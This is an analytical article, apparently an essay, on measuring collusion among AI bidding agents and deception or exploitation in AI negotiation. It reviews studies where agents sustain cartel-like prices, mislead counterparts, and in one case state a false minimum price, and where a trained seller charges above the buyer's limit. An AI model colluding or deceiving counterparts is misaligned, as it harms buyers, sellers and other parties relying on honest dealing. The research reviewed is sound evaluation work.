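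In these first-price auctions, however, the seller can't cancel a sale or look for more buyers, and high profits don't attract new bidders. Banchio and Skrzypacz did run versions with a third learning bidder and with more competition from outside. The seller's income rose, but bids stayed below the competitive level.

Legal risk is also mostly missing from these experiments. Agrawal and colleagues' overseer could restrict messages and threaten to revoke licences, but the bidders in the first-price auctions faced no penalty for anything they did. Those bidders also couldn't communicate with each other, and Fish and colleagues warn that collusion could be worse where agents can, as in an Andon Labs experiment with simulated vending businesses.

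In the worked auction, the seller could recover some of the revenue lost to collusion simply by refusing any bid below 2. If the bidders then bid 2 whenever the item is worth 4 to them and stay out otherwise, the item sells in three-quarters of rounds and the seller gets 1.5 on average, compared with 1 when both always bid 1 and 1.75 under competitive bidding.

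## Telling collusion apart from competitive bidding

Collusion is only one possible reason for low bids. In the small auction above, two bidders who always bid 1 might be deterring each other from bidding higher, or they might be following a poor rule of thumb. In other auctions, a bidder can bid low because it has hardly any competition. The seller earns less in each case, but the remedies differ. For example, hiding past bids makes threats harder to enforce but doesn't correct a poor rule of thumb.

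Caution is a weak explanation for low bids in a first-price auction. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) notes that bidders who dislike risk bid higher, accepting a smaller profit for a better chance of winning. Mistakes can also raise bids. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025), language models competed for an item that was worth the same to all of them, but they didn't know its exact value. Winners lost money, on average 2.54 with four bidders and 5.55 with seven. Errors like these could hide collusion by raising bids that would otherwise look suspiciously low.

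### The collusion index

The usual measure places the players' average profit on a scale from competition to full collusion:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}.$$

Here $\bar{\pi}$ is the average profit per player, $\pi^N$ is the profit in the single-round equilibrium, and $\pi^M$ is what each player would earn if the players maximised their joint profit. An index of 0 means competitive profit and 1 means full collusive profit. In the small auction, $\pi^N$ is 0.875 and $\pi^M$ is 1, so two bidders who always bid 1 have an index of 1.

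The index depends on which equilibrium counts as competitive, and that auction has several. In the harshest one described above, each bidder earns 0.375. With that equilibrium as the baseline, two bidders who each earn 0.875 would have an index of 0.8, even though they are playing a single-round equilibrium and not colluding.

Reading the index as a measure of collusion also assumes that only collusion can raise profits above the competitive level. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) states this assumption, saying that such profits "are only achievable with collusion between firms". The Q-learning bidders in Banchio and Skrzypacz's auctions are a counterexample, since they profited from low bids without being able to threaten each other. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) presents another, a model in which two firms that care only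 about current profit still repeatedly reach collusive prices.

A low index doesn't prove competition either. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran markets with four sellers, in which the competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. When GPT-5 nano set all four prices, the average index was −0.15, which would suggest fierce competition, even though the average price was 2.62. The sellers charged so far above the monopoly price that many customers stopped buying, so profits fell while the remaining customers paid more than a cartel would have charged. Lee therefore reports a second index based on prices, which was 1.78 for these markets.

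Changing the scale of the currency can reveal that agents are setting prices out of habit. Multiplying every amount of money by ten also multiplies the competitive and collusive prices by ten, so agents that respond to the incentives should keep the same price index. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) made this change for six open-weight models, one of them both with and without reasoning, and the index moved in six of the seven cases. For Qwen3-8B, it fell from 1.86 to 0.98. Someone who tested only the larger amounts would have seen almost exactly the monopoly price and might have inferred a cartel.

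### Three tests in an electricity market

Many economists do not consider high prices alone to be collusion. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) quotes the economist Joseph Harrington's definition, which requires a scheme of rewards and punishments that gives firms a reason to keep prices up. To check for such a scheme, a tester has to change something and watch how the agents respond.

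Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, did this with four simulated power generators. Their agents were reinforcement learners, not language models. In each round, the generators bid the price they wanted to be paid, and the market operator bought the cheapest power that the transmission lines could carry. High bids are the suspicious ones here, because the bidders are sellers. Each agent saw the market prices and its own output and profit, but not its rivals' bids.

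The experimenters trained agents in 18 versions of this market and chose three with prices above the competitive level for closer study. They then applied three tests:

- **Punishment.** They forced one generator to make whatever bid would earn it the most in the current round. If the agents are colluding, the others should respond with lower bids that hurt the deviator, then return to their old bids.
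- **Short-sightedness.** They retrained the agents with a very low discount factor and almost no memory. Collusion depends on later rounds, so prices should fall.
- **One-shot best responses.** They let each generator in turn switch to its most profitable immediate bid, over and over. Under collusion, the first to switch should gain at first and end up worse off once the others follow.

| Market | Response to a forced deviation | Short-sighted agents | Repeated best responses |
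|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand, large cost differences | Rivals cut their bids, then restored them | No general fall in bids, but punishment stopped | Early gains, then mostly lower profits |
| Low demand, medium cost differences | Two of three rivals reacted strongly | No general fall in bids, but punishment stopped | Early gains, then lower profits for all |
| Medium demand, large cost differences | No clear punishment | Bids close to before, still no punishment | No such pattern |

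Seredyński and Tsaousoglou attribute the high prices in the third market to market power. When a transmission line is full, customers beyond it can't buy from cheaper generators elsewhere, so a local generator can charge more without any help from its rivals. In the versions without line limits, markups were generally modest. An index based on profit or price alone would not have separated this market from the other two.

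The evidence for collusion in the two low-demand markets is weaker than their passing three tests suggests. If the agents were colluding, making them short-sighted should have lowered prices, but bids did not consistently fall in any of the three markets. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou still count this test as evidence of collusion in the low-demand markets because the short-sighted agents stopped punishing deviations. But the test also shortened the agents' memory, and an agent with almost no memory can hardly respond to an earlier deviation, however much it cares about the future. Shortening the horizon and the memory separately would have been more informative. The short-sighted agents' high bids also suggest, as Seredyński and Tsaousoglou acknowledge, that market power partly explains prices in the low-demand markets too.

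### When a reply counts as punishment

A seller that lowers its price after a rival does so may be protecting its current sales. Tran and Yu calculate that in the two-seller pricing game Fish and colleagues used, a seller interested only in current profit would cut its price by about 29 to 44% as much as its rival did, so only a larger cut suggests punishment.

To measure the response, they copy a running market, force one seller in the copy to cut its price by 10%, and compare the other seller's next price with its price in the undisturbed original. Both versions use the same random draws as far as possible, so any difference comes from the cut. As a check, they applied the method to agents they had told to punish, and it detected the punishment.

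The method distinguished two kinds of agents whose outward behavior looked the same. Tran and Yu trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, against either a tit-for-tat seller or one that kept undercutting unless a price war deterred it. They then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself. The profits in the table are from one training run of each kind, and the last column is measured in rounds of competitive profit.

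| Trained against | Profit relative to competition | Share of a 10% cut that the other seller followed | Gain to the seller that cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1.50 times | 0% | +0.39 |
| A persistent undercutter | 1.49 times | 100% | −0.18 |

Both pairs settled on a price of twice their cost and earned almost the same profit, but undercutting was profitable only in the first pair. The agent in that pair had learned to avoid undercutting as if it would be punished, but had not learned to punish it. The second kind of training produced agents that punished undercutting in only four of nine runs.

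Tran and Yu prompted nine language-model pricing agents without training them. Only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, and it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. They also found that observed prices alone can suggest punishment where there is none. Fish and colleagues had inferred punishment partly from sellers' tendency to follow their rival's previous price. Tran and Yu found the same correlation in a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, even though they had told it to care only about the current round, which gave it no reason to punish.

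Cheating may pay even when a single price cut loses money. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning sellers and then stopped their learning. A one-round price cut lost money in 92% of pairs, which looks like deterrence. But they calculated that the best possible plan against each seller's fixed strategy would earn 17.5% more on average than the seller's partner was making. In 960 pairs, the sellers also lowered their prices after a forced price rise. Punishing a price rise would be an unusual way to enforce a cartel, although some theoretical strategies do punish any departure from the agreed price.

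Tests for punishment can also miss harm to buyers. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows that learning algorithms can get stuck at high prices without any punishment.

### Bids that are normal one by one

All these methods look for bids or prices that are unusual in themselves, or for replies to a deviation. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement that harms the seller even though the distribution of each bidder's bids, taken separately (the "marginal" of the title), looks exactly like a competitive one.

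Suppose two bidders in a first-price auction each bid an amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely. Each bids 1/2 on average. The seller receives the higher bid, and its average depends on how the two bids move together:

- If they are always equal, the higher bid is the same as either one, so the seller gets 1/2 on average.
- If they are independent, the chance that both are below some amount $x$ is $x^2$, which makes the average of the higher bid 2/3.
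- If they are opposed, so that one bidder bids $b$ when the other bids $1-b$, the higher bid is always between 1/2 and 1 and averages 3/4.

When the two bidders bid in step, the seller gets 1/2 instead of the 2/3 it would get from independent bids. Taking turns to bid high would be a mistake for the bidders, because the seller would then get more than it would from independent bids.

Real bids also depend on public information, such as the size of an order. Xu and colleagues therefore split each bid into a part that this information explains and a remainder. The remainders are independent under competition but move together in the harmful arrangement, even though each bidder's remainder keeps its usual distribution.

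An auditor who examines one bidder at a time cannot detect this, because the bidder's record has the same distribution in both cases. A test that wrongly flags 5% of honest bidders will also flag 5% of colluding ones, however much data it uses. This holds only if the shared influence is new in every round. If it carries over between rounds, it leaves a detectable pattern in each bidder's bids.

The bidders could achieve this without messages by sharing a secret key and combining it with public information about each round to generate the same random number. Two companies could also do it by accident if they use the same language model and it reacts to the same information in the same way.

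Nothing enforces the arrangement, and it is not an equilibrium. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a bidder that knows the shared adjustment earns more by following only half of it. If both bidders keep making the best reply to each other, the adjustment shrinks to zero and competition returns. The bidders also do not always gain, even if the seller loses. Against an outsider that always bids 0.9, two bidders who move together win less often, and their combined profit falls from 0.0093 to 0.0050.

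*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) proposes a different audit based on an agent's own data. As Xu and colleagues describe it, an agent passes if no systematic change to its past bids would have earned it more. In their simulations, coordinated bidders did no worse on this test than honest bidders with equally noisy bids, so an auditor lenient enough to pass the honest bidders would also pass the coordinated ones. Comparing the two coordinated bidders' records with each other reliably revealed the coordination in simulation.

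### A correlation of 0.053

Xu and colleagues looked for accidental coordination in 20 language models from 19 developers. They gave each model three different prompts to make 60 bidding agents, which all bid on the same artificial orders for 200 rounds. They then removed the part of each bid that six features of the order could explain and measured the correlation between what was left of the bids.

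They repeated this at five sampling temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and at 0 the model nearly always picks the most likely one. The table shows the results from their strictest method.

| Temperature | Two agents with the same model | 95% confidence interval | Two agents with different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.070 | −0.025 to +0.154 | +0.006 |
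| 0.3 | +0.053 | +0.030 to +0.078 | +0.0001 |
| 0.6 | +0.009 | −0.025 to +0.031 | +0.002 |
| 1.0 | −0.008 | −0.032 to +0.014 | +0.001 |
| 1.4 | −0.004 | −0.024 to +0.015 | −0.001 |

The main result is that, at a temperature of 0.3, agents that share a model show a correlation of +0.053 and the others practically none. This is the only temperature at which the interval for agents with the same model excludes zero. The overall decline as temperature rises is statistically significant, which makes sense because independent randomness in each agent's bids should weaken any link between them. Xu and colleagues suggest that regulators could require higher temperatures. Many agents may already run at a higher temperature, because the default was 1.0 for all four providers in Lee's experiment, and the GPT-5 models accepted no other setting.

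If the two uniform bids in the example above had a correlation of 0.053, the seller would lose less than 1% of its income, compared with a quarter if they were perfectly correlated. An auditor with data on just one pair of bidders would need about 2,800 rounds for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation this small, at a false-positive rate of 5%, but the auction that Arumugam and colleagues use has only six rounds.

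Honest bidders can be far more correlated than that. Xu and colleagues also examined 24 days of auctions on the Ethereum blockchain, where specialised companies bid for the right to have their block of transactions added next. To flag no more than 5% of apparently honest pairs, an auditor would have to set the correlation threshold between 0.50 and 0.81, depending on how thoroughly the auditor had first removed pairs that might share an operator. These bidders were not language models, but the result suggests that an effect of 0.053 would be too small to detect in a market like this.

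The experiment therefore shows that copies of a model can bid alike in ways that public information doesn't explain, but it gives little reason to expect serious losses. It covered mostly small or older models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Results also varied widely around the average, from −0.05 for one developer's models to +0.17 for another's, so a seller facing two copies of a model whose bids are strongly correlated could lose more than the average implies.

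### Correlation without intent

Whether accidental correlation is a failure depends on what the test is meant to measure. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) contrasts Harrington's definition with the view that high prices harm consumers, whatever strategy or algorithm produces them. On that view, the seller's loss matters even if neither bidder is aware of the other.

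The loss is still better classified as an externality of using one model on both sides than as a strategic failure of the agents. Neither agent responds to the other or gives up a profitable bid for fear of retaliation, and either could behave the same way in a market without the other. If the two companies had deliberately installed a shared key, it would be collusion, even though the bids could be identical. Auditors would have to examine the software or the companies' communications to tell the difference.

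The classification affects the remedy. Training an agent not to retaliate would not reduce correlated bids, but using different models might. Xu and colleagues recommend counting a market's independent decision-makers instead of trying to prove a conspiracy. In one day of the Ethereum data, 40 bidding identities belonged to 23 identifiable operators or separate bidders, and grouping the identities accordingly more than tripled a standard measure of market concentration.

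### What an auction test needs to record

A table of average payoffs can't support a finding of collusion. The tester needs records that separate the possible explanations.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Every bidder's value and bid in each round, with the information available to each | Whether bids move together more than shared information explains |
| Bids after a forced deviation, alongside an undisturbed copy of the match | Whether rivals punish, and whether deviating pays |
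| Matches with a shorter horizon but the same memory, and with less memory but the same horizon | Whether low bids depend on later rounds |
| Matches with all amounts multiplied by ten | Whether agents follow a fixed habit |
| Matches with new partners and with different models | Whether the pattern belongs to one pair or one model |

The strongest evidence of collusion would be low bids combined with punishment that makes deviating unprofitable and weakens when later rounds matter less. Testers should force deviations that last several rounds as well as one, because Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's sellers could have gained much more from a longer plan. Tests that involve memory should also include a complete wipe, since Cahyono found that partial memory often sustained collusion.

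In the six-round auction, a tester could force one bidder to bid 2 after both had been bidding 1. If the rival then bids 2 or 3 on an item worth 4 to it, the bid could be punishment or a sensible attempt to win. A bid of 2 on an item worth only 2 to the rival is better evidence of punishment, because the rival can't profit from it but can make the other bidder's low bids lose. If the rival makes such bids after the deviation and not in the undisturbed copy, punishment is the likelier explanation. The published collusion scores can't provide this evidence, because they come from matches against a scripted partner that always bids low and so never deviates or punishes.

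## Negotiation games: what bargaining adds

In a negotiation, two players can lose the whole surplus as well as divide it unevenly, because nothing changes hands unless both agree. In an auction, the item still changes hands when bids are low, and somebody gains. Many negotiation games also let the players talk, which gives an agent the chance to lie.

### Four forms of the game

In the simplest form, both players state their demands at the same time. In alternating offers, one side proposes and the other accepts, walks away or makes a counter-offer. When they are bargaining over a single price, the experimenter usually gives each side a reservation price, the worst price it should accept. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) defines the buyer's share of the surplus as

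$$\frac{b-p}{b-s},$$

where $b$ is the buyer's limit, $s$ the seller's limit and $p$ the agreed price. If the buyer would pay up to $60 and the seller would accept $40, a price of $45 gives the buyer 75% of the surplus. At $65, the buyer would be worse off than with no deal.

When two sides bargain only over a price, one side's gain is always the other's loss, but when they bargain over several issues, both can gain. In the job-offer game of *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), a hiring manager and a candidate negotiate matters such as salary, signing bonus, vacation days and start date, and each scores the outcome using a private table of points. If the candidate cares most about salary and the manager about the start date, both gain when the manager concedes on salary and the candidate concedes on the start date.

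In free-text haggling, the players also send each other messages in their own words. The experimenter writes the private facts given to each side, and can therefore compare an agent's messages with the facts it received.

| Form | What the experimenter knows | What this makes measurable |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous demands | The sum to be divided and both demands | Agreement rate, each side's share |
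| Alternating offers over a price | Both limits and every offer | Share of surplus, delay, deals worse than no deal |
| Several issues with private values | What each option is worth to each side | Surplus wasted even when the players agree |
| Free-text haggling | Each side's private facts and all messages | False statements, concessions that follow a message |

Delay can waste surplus too. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which studies bargaining in supply chains, therefore reports efficiency both with and without a cost for each extra round. If each round of delay shrinks the surplus by 10%, a deal reached in the fifth round delivers 66% of what it would have delivered in the first.

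### Why refusal can score as well as fairness

In the single-item game that Arumugam and colleagues use, two players divide 10 points, and any pair of demands that adds up to exactly 10 is an equilibrium. An equilibrium split can therefore be fair or unfair.

Suppose the opponent demands 8. The agent can accept the remaining 2 or refuse by demanding more. The score for each choice depends on which of the two definitions of exploitability is used. One is the opponent's lead over the agent, and the other is the opponent's payoff minus the fair payoff, which is 5 here. A lower score is better under both.

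| Outcome | Agent gets | Opponent gets | Opponent's lead | Opponent's payoff minus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent concedes | 2 | 8 | 6 | +3 |
| Agent refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Both demand 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Refusing is as good as a fair deal under the first definition and better under the second. Yet an agent that refuses gives up 2 points, and all 10 are wasted. Refusing could still be sensible against an opponent that might learn to ask for less, but the scripted opponents in the exploit pool demand 7 or 8 in every round, whatever the agent does.

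In one of the main published results, Arumugam and colleagues report that Qwen has zero exploitability in this game after SEPO training, and an externality cost of 0.60, which they define for negotiation as the breakdown rate. Any deal with an opponent that demands 7 or 8 leaves the agent at least 4 points behind. If the exploitability figure is the opponent's lead, as it is in the Prisoner's Dilemma, an average of zero means that Qwen made no deals with these opponents.

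An agent that demanded 5 in every round, regardless of its opponent, would get similar results and have zero exploitability. If the conceding opponent accepts an even split, the agent would average 2.5 points against the training pool, compared with 2.17 for Qwen, and its negotiations would break down with four of the seven opponents across the three pools, or 57%.

The untrained Gemma model also had zero exploitability in this game. Arumugam and colleagues attribute this to the model working out the best reply, which is to demand whatever the opponent leaves. But against an opponent that demands 8, that reply earns the agent only 2 points and leaves it 6 points behind. Zero exploitability therefore suggests that Gemma refused such demands instead.

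The separate penalty for breakdown is too small to correct the problem. With the published weights, an agent that concedes to a demand of 8 loses 3.0 × 6 = 18 points, or 10.8 if payoffs are rescaled so that an even split counts as 3, while one that refuses loses 1.8. Scoring the agent by how close it comes to the best reply would have the opposite fault, since an agent that gave in to every bully would get a perfect score. Reporting the breakdown rate and the division of completed deals separately would be better.

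### An even split that wastes a third of the surplus

Suppose two players are dividing two books, two hats and two balls. The first values each book at 6, each hat at 3 and each ball at 1. The second values them at 1, 3 and 6.

| Deal | First player | Second player | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each takes one of everything | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| First takes both books and a hat; second takes both balls and a hat | 15 | 15 | 30 |
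| First takes both books and both hats; second takes both balls | 18 | 12 | 30 |

An agent that accepts one of everything wastes a third of the available surplus, even though the deal looks fair because both players get the same number of points. A score based on the gap between the players doesn't measure this waste. The total alone isn't enough either, because it can't distinguish the second deal from the third. Both reach 30 and leave each player better off than the even split.

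The better deals are hard to find when the players don't know each other's values and make their demands simultaneously. If the first player asks for both books and a hat while the second still asks for one of everything, together they have asked for three books, and both get nothing. The first player loses less by asking for one book and one hat but no ball. This gives up only 1 point and shows the second player that both balls may be available. But this approach takes time, and the game lasts only four rounds.

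Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, built a task around the same temptation. Two agents divide 100 units each of two goods. Each agent values one good twice as much as the other, and they prefer different goods. In the basic version, splitting both goods evenly yields 75% of the maximum joint value. Two small Llama models negotiating in free text averaged 75% and 76% when they reached a deal, about the same as even splits. When the experimenters required a fixed format for offers and had a program check each message against the rules, the averages rose to 78% and 83%.

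Larger models also leave surplus unclaimed. In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), a benchmark of 160 trading tasks, Claude came close to the maximum joint value in 21.2% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 14.5%. Only about 8% of each model's results were efficient and also divided the value reasonably evenly.

Lack of information only partly explains this. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) gave agents access to the other side's preferences. The agents formed early beliefs about what their partner wanted, but those beliefs had modest effects on the outcome and often helped the partner rather than the agent. Making the agents fill in a template of what they would give and ask for didn't improve efficiency either.

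### NegotiationArena and six-party talks

The first large tests with free-text messages used models that are now several generations old, but the test designs are still useful. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) introduced NegotiationArena, a platform with three games. In one, the players traded two kinds of resources. In another, a buyer and a seller haggled over an object. In the third, an ultimatum game extended to allow counter-offers, one player proposed how to divide $100, and both lost everything if they couldn't agree.

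GPT-4 showed some human bargaining habits in the buyer–seller game. The final price rose with the seller's opening price (a rank correlation of 0.72), and both sides tended to propose the midpoint of the last two offers. Splitting the difference this way rewards whoever opens with the more extreme offer. GPT-4 also split the difference where doing so made no sense. When the object was worth far more to the buyer than it cost the seller, the buyer responded to the opening price with a higher one in 41% of games.

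Bianchi and colleagues then told one GPT-4 player to be cunning and insulting. In the ultimatum game, this player won 82% of the games that did not end in a tie, yet its average payoff was about the same as an ordinary player's, roughly $49. Its tactics led to no agreement more often, and the win rate excluded those games because they counted as ties. The same flaw makes refusal look safe in the demand game, because a breakdown leaves no gap between the players' payoffs.

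Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, extended the game to six parties negotiating over a project such as an airport. Each party had a secret score for every option on five issues and a minimum total it should accept. A deal passed if it met the minimums of at least five parties, including the project's proposer and its funder. Only about 55 of the 720 possible deals did. The experimenters recorded whether the final deal passed, what it was worth to each party, how often agents proposed deals below their own minimums, and whether they revealed their secret scores.

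With the best prompt, GPT-4 agents reached a deal acceptable to at least five parties in 81% of runs and to all six in 33%. So in roughly half the runs, the deal passed but left one party below its minimum. In two-player bargaining, either player could block such a deal. Abdelnabi and colleagues also tested greedy agents and saboteurs. They told the saboteur to isolate one party by promoting deals that this party would oppose but others might support, so the game also tests for coalitions that harm an outsider.

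The format is still in use. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), several parties negotiate repeatedly over five issues, each with four options.

### Bargaining against a known opponent

When two language models negotiate, either one may have caused a poor result. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by replacing the opponent with a program that has a hidden price limit, a level of urgency and a temperament. These settings determine the program's offers and replies, and GPT-5.2 only puts them into words. Because the experimenters know the program's rules, they can calculate the best strategy against it.

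They tested 13 models in 1,800 negotiations each. In two-thirds of these, some price would have suited both sides.

| Agent | Deals, when one was possible | Average share of surplus, counting failed talks as zero |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 60.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 18.9% |
| Fixed rule: concede 30% of the remaining distance each time | 99.9% | 38.7% |

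Agreement rates barely distinguish the current models. Doubao, from ByteDance, closed more deals than any other model but took a much smaller share than Claude. A rule that ignores the opponent closed as many deals as Doubao. Even the two strongest models earned only about 77% of what the calculated best strategy would have.

In the remaining third of negotiations, no price could satisfy both sides, so the right result was no deal. Twelve of the thirteen models never made a deal in these negotiations, and the other made one in fewer than 1% of them. Some models still broke hard rules, for example by making an offer beyond their own limit. The highest violation rate was 2.1% of negotiations.

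Zhang and colleagues also compared opponents whose messages gave clues to their temperament with similar opponents whose messages did not. Every model took a smaller share when it had the clues, by between 0.9 and 6.3 percentage points, even though the clues should have helped. The difference was statistically clear for nine of the 13 models. They suggest that friendly messages led agents to concede too much and that pressure made their play brittle.

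Total surplus can also hide differences in how agents bargain. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), a program that calculated its moves rejected many offers, people made concessions to be fair, and language models accepted most offers.

### What language adds and what it costs

An agent that can write messages can try to persuade, bluff about its price limit, invent a rival buyer or promise a later concession. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) studied how often agents mislead and whether doing so benefits them. In each round, a buyer and a seller each sent a price and a message. They traded at the midpoint of the two prices once the buyer's price reached the seller's. In some negotiations, one side knew both limits and the other knew only its own.

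A separate language model rated the informed side's honesty from 0, for outright lies, to 4, for being helpful even against its own interest. A score of 1 meant statements that were misleading but technically true. When only one side was informed, each of the five models tested averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 in that role. In one exchange, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that would have accepted $1.29 described $1.95 as a fair price.

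However, misleading the other side was not profitable. The informed side got less than half the surplus in all ten combinations of model and role, although theory predicts it should get most of it. Uninformed agents had no precise limit to aim for, so they opened with extreme offers, and informed agents conceded more. Removing GPT-5.2's messages roughly halved the uninformed buyer's advantage but made no clear difference to the uninformed seller's, so much of the effect came from the offers themselves. When the researchers trained a small Qwen model only to make a profit, it became less honest, and one trained seller charged more on average than the buyer's limit.

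Language also makes measurement less certain. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues had a second model repeat the honesty ratings, it ranked the experiments in almost the same order but often disagreed about what counted as misleading and what counted as lying. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses a narrower test, which counts a message as false only if it makes a flat claim that the agent's private facts or the earlier conversation contradict, such as an invented rival offer, a false deadline or the denial of a known defect. This is easier to check, but the test probably wouldn't count calling $1.95 a fair price as false. Promises are harder to check, because the tester has to continue the game long enough to see whether the agent keeps them.

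Software can fail to recognise an agreement. In one set of 30 free-text negotiations, Albayaydh and Zhao's software recorded three failures to agree. They read the transcripts and found that two of the three had ended in agreement, which the software had missed because the agents had not used the exact format it expected.

### Where hard bargaining ends and exploiting begins

If an agent gets 6 of 10 points against a skilled opponent and 8 against a naive one, the extra 2 points are what it gained from the naive opponent's weakness. Testers can measure that gain, but the measurement doesn't show whether taking those points is wrong.

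The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes harmful exploitation, which leaves the victim worse off, from exploitation that benefits both sides but is unfair. Charging a buyer more than its limit may be harmful exploitation. An 8–2 split could only be the mutually beneficial kind, since the player with 2 points would otherwise get none.

Philosophers disagree about what would make such a deal exploitative. Wood's *Exploitation* (1995) defines exploitation as taking advantage of someone's vulnerability, which is not wrong by definition. *Exploitation and the Vulnerability Clause* (2014) discusses Mikhail Valdman's proposal that the wrong of exploitation is extracting excessive benefits from someone who can't reasonably refuse. Benjamin Ferguson objects to accounts based on unfair distribution alone, because they would make exploitation pervasive. By that standard, almost any uneven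 deal in these games would be exploitative.

There is a good case for letting an agent bargain hard. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, the company wants Claude to act on behalf of its "principals", the people whose instructions it follows, while still giving weight to the interests of others. A buyer's agent that always offered the midpoint would give away money its client could have kept. The seller can refuse a low offer and may have a capable agent of its own.

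But a duty to the client doesn't justify every tactic. *Avoiding harm*, a chapter of the constitution, compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but respects the safety codes that protect others. Another passage, quoted in *Claude's constitution is an excellent guide for humans too*, says Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, though it may keep its opinions to itself. An agent can open with an extreme price, keep its limit secret and refuse to move without breaking this rule. In practice, Claude Opus 4.7 had an average honesty score of 1.11, the lowest of the five models that Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested. In one negotiation, it stated a minimum price about $1 above its real one.

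A truthful agent could still take nearly everything from a confused or desperate opponent, and benchmarks can reward this. In a third of TERMS-Bench negotiations, the opponent is under extra time pressure, and an agent that takes more from that opponent scores higher. Zhang and colleagues say that this setting "directly probes exploitation of counterpart time pressure". To test for safety, experimenters could keep both price limits fixed, vary only the opponent's urgency, experience or alternatives, and record how much more the agent takes from weaker opponents.

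Teaching agents to ease off whenever an opponent pleads hardship would create a different weakness, because opponents can fake hardship. When Bianchi and colleagues told a GPT-4 player to fake desperation and beg, its payoff against an ordinary GPT-4 player rose by about 20%. A test of restraint should therefore include both opponents in real need and opponents who are pretending, and give the agent some way to tell them apart.

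## What happens when a stronger model faces a weaker one

Experimenters can test directly whether a capable agent takes advantage of a less capable one by changing only the model on one side and keeping the goods, roles and instructions the same. If a buyer pays more for the same bicycle when a weaker model bargains for them, the difference in price is what using the weaker model cost the buyer.

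Tests with scripted opponents measure the performance of one agent. Arumugam and colleagues score an agent against a pool of aggressive scripts, which shows how much it loses to hard bargainers. Zhang and colleagues use a programmed counterpart that treats every agent alike. In comparable negotiations, its average price in the second round hardly varied across the 13 agents it faced, so differences in the results come from the agents. But nobody can talk such a program into selling below its limit, a mistake some language models make. When two models meet, the result depends on both, so testers also need to know how each does against a copy of itself.

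### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market for second-hand goods that the company ran in December 2025 among 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices and in what bargaining style. The answers became the instructions for that person's agent, which had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting the people they represented.

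Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel, with the same employees and goods. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The employees didn't know about this difference. They exchanged goods only for the deals made in one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

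| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Price received for the same item, as seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item, as buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Price of 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku in the other | +$3.64 | 0.011 |
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |

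The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect. The average price across the four markets was $20.05, so a weaker agent cost its owner roughly an eighth of the average price, whether the owner was buying or selling. In the most striking case, the same broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

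Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 in the table, but the two averages cover different goods, so the mix of items may explain some of the gap. The $2.45 is the better estimate of what a weaker agent cost a buyer. But it averages over all sellers, so it doesn't show whether Opus sellers took more from Haiku buyers than Haiku sellers did.

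The participants did not seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave deals made by Opus agents an average of 4.05 and deals made by Haiku agents 4.06. If the ends of the scale stood for buyer and seller, though, Opus's gains as buyer and as seller would cancel out in this average. Other answers also showed no clear preference for Opus. People rated their satisfaction with Opus's deals 0.22 points higher on a seven-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. The survey was too small to rule out a moderate preference for Opus.

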